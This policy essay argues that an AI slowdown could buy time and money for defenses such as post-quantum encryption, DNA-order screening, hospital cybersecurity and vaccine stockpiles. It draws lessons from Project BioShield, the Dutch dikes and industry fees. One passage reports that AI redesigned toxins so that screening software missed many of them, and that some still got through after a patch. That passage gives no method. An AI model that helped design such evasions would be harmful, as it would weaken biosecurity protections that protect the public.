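*Mind the Gap* (Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a million websites from 11 places around the world and found the same divide. By March 2026, nearly half of the sites that could be tracked throughout the study used quantum-resistant key exchange by default. Large hosting and network companies accounted for most of this adoption, while government-run and self-hosted sites mostly still used the old methods. Adoption in a country or industry had little to do with official timetables. Many sites with the new encryption still accepted outdated versions of the old kind.

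Slower organizations have at least begun to look at the problem. In a survey by Sectigo, which sells security certificates, 38 percent said they had fully assessed their exposure (Ivezic, 2026, *State of Crypto Agility 2026*). The figure was 14 percent in a different sample in 2025. Signatures are further behind than key exchange (Ivezic, 2026, *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*). NIST must also test products before agencies can rely on them, and a NIST official told CyberScoop that the testing queue would be much shorter if the agency had not lost staff.

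All of this happened without a disaster. Then, on 30 November 2026, Anthropic published an attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM that an unreleased model had found. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, judged that the attack would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already infeasible. The group expected the attack to improve but recommended continuing the move away from the old encryption, which a quantum computer could break far more easily. It also advised building systems that can quickly switch from one encryption method to another.

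Two days later American agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency urged operators of classified and military networks to speed up at once (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said these discoveries were separate from the published papers (*An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography*, 2026). NIST (2026) kept its standards and told organizations to "aggressively accelerate" the change.

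It is too early to see whether anyone has moved faster. But when this alarm came, the standards were finished, common software already included them, and a presidential order set the dates, so officials could respond just by telling people to hurry. The preparedness plans that followed COVID-19 needed new money from Congress and mostly didn't get it.

A slowdown would be useful here. If AI would otherwise break today's key exchange in 2029, a two-year delay would postpone the break until after the 2030 deadline for the most sensitive federal systems. The delay would do much less for a county server that nobody updates.

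### Project BioShield

Congress can also commit money years ahead. Drug companies had little reason to develop treatments for anthrax or smallpox, because almost nobody catches either. The only likely customer was the government, which might lose interest before a product was ready. Project BioShield, which President Bush signed into law in July 2004, set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to reassure the companies. The health department could promise to buy a product still years from approval, and it normally paid on delivery.

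The fund bought vaccines against anthrax and smallpox, antitoxins for anthrax and botulism, a smallpox drug and treatments for radiation exposure. Its first big contract, worth $877.5 million, went to a small company called VaxGen in 2004 for a new anthrax vaccine. The government canceled it two years later when VaxGen missed a deadline for starting a trial. Taxpayers lost little because the government paid on delivery, but critics said this rule kept large companies away and let small ones run out of cash halfway through development. In 2006 Congress created BARDA to fund that middle stage of development.

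Congress then funded BARDA partly by taking money from BioShield. Over the decade it moved roughly $2 billion of BioShield's $5.6 billion to other uses, including basic research and pandemic flu. Some of these transfers were sensible, since there would have been less to buy without BARDA. Still, a company deciding whether to trust a ten-year funding promise could see that the fund was shrinking.

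After the fund ended in 2013, Congress authorized another $2.8 billion for five years but decided the actual amount each year. It provided $255 million in 2014, less than half the old yearly average. BioShield survived the change and was getting $735 million by 2020, but companies could no longer plan around a known sum.

Even when a fund's money is protected, the supplies it buys may not be maintained. The stockpile once held about 20 million doses of a newer smallpox vaccine that also protects against mpox. Nearly all had expired by May 2022, when mpox began spreading in the United States, and officials had only about 2,400 usable doses.

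The Prevention and Public Health Fund fared worse, because a legislature keeps an earlier one's promise only if breaking it would anger somebody powerful. The 2010 health care law promised the fund $15 billion over ten years without a yearly vote, but in 2012 Congress took $6.25 billion of its future money to help pay doctors who treat Medicare patients.

### The Dutch dikes

On the night of 31 January 1953 the North Sea broke through the dikes of the southwestern Netherlands and killed 1,836 people. The country built huge barriers in response and finished the last of them in 1997, when few voters were probably still thinking about the flood.

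The work has continued because the law sets a standard for every stretch of major dike. Under the rules in force since 2017, by 2050 nobody living behind one should face more than a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of dying in a flood. Regional water boards inspect the dikes and can find that one is too low whether or not anyone is worried about floods. A stretch that falls short goes into a national repair program. A separate Delta Fund, created by a 2012 law, provides more than €1 billion a year, and its budget is planned more than a decade ahead. The water boards, which collect their own taxes, pay half the cost of strengthening the main dikes.

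The system has not run perfectly. About a third of the main defenses fell short in a 2011 assessment, and repairs have been slow and more expensive than planned. That same year the national government, looking for savings, agreed with the water boards that the boards would pay more of the cost. The country also had reminders of the danger when rivers flooded in 1993 and 1995, the second time forcing about 250,000 people to evacuate. A program against engineered pandemics might never get such reminders.

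Other countries could copy the Dutch standard, inspections and tax, but not the geography. More than half of the Netherlands could flood, so most taxpayers there are protecting themselves or someone nearby, whereas most of the benefit of disease surveillance goes to people in other countries.

### Mandates, fees and promises to buy

A mandate shifts the cost from the government to whoever owns the thing at risk. After the Northridge earthquake of 1994 damaged several hospitals, California gave hospitals until 2008 to strengthen, replace or close the buildings most likely to collapse, mostly at their own expense. The legislature later allowed extensions to 2013 and, for some, 2020. By 2020, long after the earthquake had left the news, hospitals had dealt with nearly all of the dangerous buildings.

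An industry fee can pay for enforcement of such rules. A 2003 blackout cut power to about 50 million people in North America, and Congress responded in 2005 by making reliability standards for the grid mandatory. The industry writes the standards, federal regulators approve them, and charges passed on to electricity customers fund the enforcement body. The standards have covered cybersecurity since 2008, with fines that have reached $10 million, but the standards mostly leave out the local networks that carry power to homes.

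Money from fees can also be diverted or left unspent. American air passengers have paid a security fee since the attacks of September 11, but a 2013 budget deal directs more than $1 billion a year of it to reducing the deficit. Electricity customers paid a fee from 1983 to 2014 for disposing of nuclear waste. That fund has more than $40 billion on its books, but Congress must vote before anyone can spend it, and the country still has no permanent place for the waste.

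Since 1992, drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration to review their products under a more durable arrangement. The law lets the agency collect these fees only if Congress keeps its regular funding above a set level, so if Congress cut funding below that level and tried to rely on fees instead, the agency would lose the fees too. The companies also get the faster reviews they want.

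A government or charity can instead promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet or is in short supply. Fan and colleagues list these advance market commitments among the tools for encouraging new vaccines. The best-known one began in 2009, when five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia. Companies that agreed to sell at a low price for ten years got a bonus on their early doses. Poor countries received the vaccines much sooner than usual, though critics thought the bonus was too generous for products that Pfizer and GSK had already largely developed. Such a contract would be harder to write for a vaccine against an unknown germ.

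### Attaching them to a slowdown

A law that slowed AI could include mandates and fees, because neither needs a yearly vote. New standards are harder to produce in time. The first quantum-resistant cryptography standards took eight years, so a two-year slowdown could be used to enforce existing standards but would probably end before anyone agreed on complicated new ones.

| Defense | Who would pay | How to test it | What is missing |
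|---|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | DNA companies and their customers | place disguised orders for dangerous sequences | a binding rule everywhere |
| Quantum-resistant encryption | owners of each system | scan connections | staff at small organizations |
| Replacing old hospital and utility systems | patients, customers and taxpayers | inspection | money and a deadline |
| Cleaner air in schools | local taxpayers | measure the airflow | a duty to provide it |
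| Standby vaccine plants | national governments | a practice production run | a known product |
| Outbreak detection | national governments | plant samples for laboratories to find | agreement on how good is good enough |

DNA screening is the easiest to require. The European Commission proposed requiring it in December 2025, and an American bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would have the Commerce Department write similar rules. One objection is that customers could order from countries without such rules. Another is that a passing test result for screening software goes out of date. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers showed that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After the software's makers patched it, about 3 percent of the most dangerous versions still got through.

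Hospitals are a harder case. In January 2025 the US health department proposed requiring them to encrypt patient data, use stronger logins and divide their networks into sections. It estimated that this would cost the health sector about $9 billion in the first year. Hospital groups asked the government to withdraw the rule because it included no funding. Their objection was reasonable, because a rural hospital that already loses money might have to cut care to pay for security.

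A House bill reintroduced in 2025 would copy the power grid's arrangement and let an industry body write cybersecurity rules for water systems under the EPA's supervision. The industry sued over the EPA's rules in 2023, and it would be less likely to sue over rules it had written. But the bill covers only systems serving at least 3,300 people, which leaves out roughly four-fifths of all water systems, including many of those least able to protect themselves.

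AI companies could pay for some of this. In 2025 Amodei suggested a tax of perhaps 3 percent on the revenue from AI models, mainly to share the wealth if AI put many people out of work. The tax would raise $3 billion, slightly more than CISA's 2026 budget, on every $100 billion of sales. But displaced workers would have a strong claim to the money, and a government that depended on AI revenue might be less willing to slow AI down.

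In biology, money and rules may not be enough. Moulange writes in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* that an attacker can choose among more than 1,500 germs known to infect people, while defenders have to prepare for all of them. Researchers often announce that an AI tool will speed up vaccine development without checking whether vaccine developers want it. Moulange proposes giving government and academic defenders early access to the best models and running randomized trials to measure how much the tools help. Such trials could show whether a laboratory designs a vaccine faster, but not whether a country is ready for an engineered pandemic, and there is no equivalent of the Y2K tests in which programmers set computer clocks forward.

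A slowdown could provide the missing deadline if the law set its end date. Legislators could move that date, though, and hospitals that were behind would have a reason to ask for more time. One solution might be to let AI companies shorten the slowdown by a fixed amount once they had paid for a specified list of repairs and inspectors had confirmed the work. The companies would then lose money for every month the work was late. But they would lobby for a short list of cheap repairs, and safety researchers who wanted the time for alignment would have good reason to object to shortening the slowdown in exchange for repairs.
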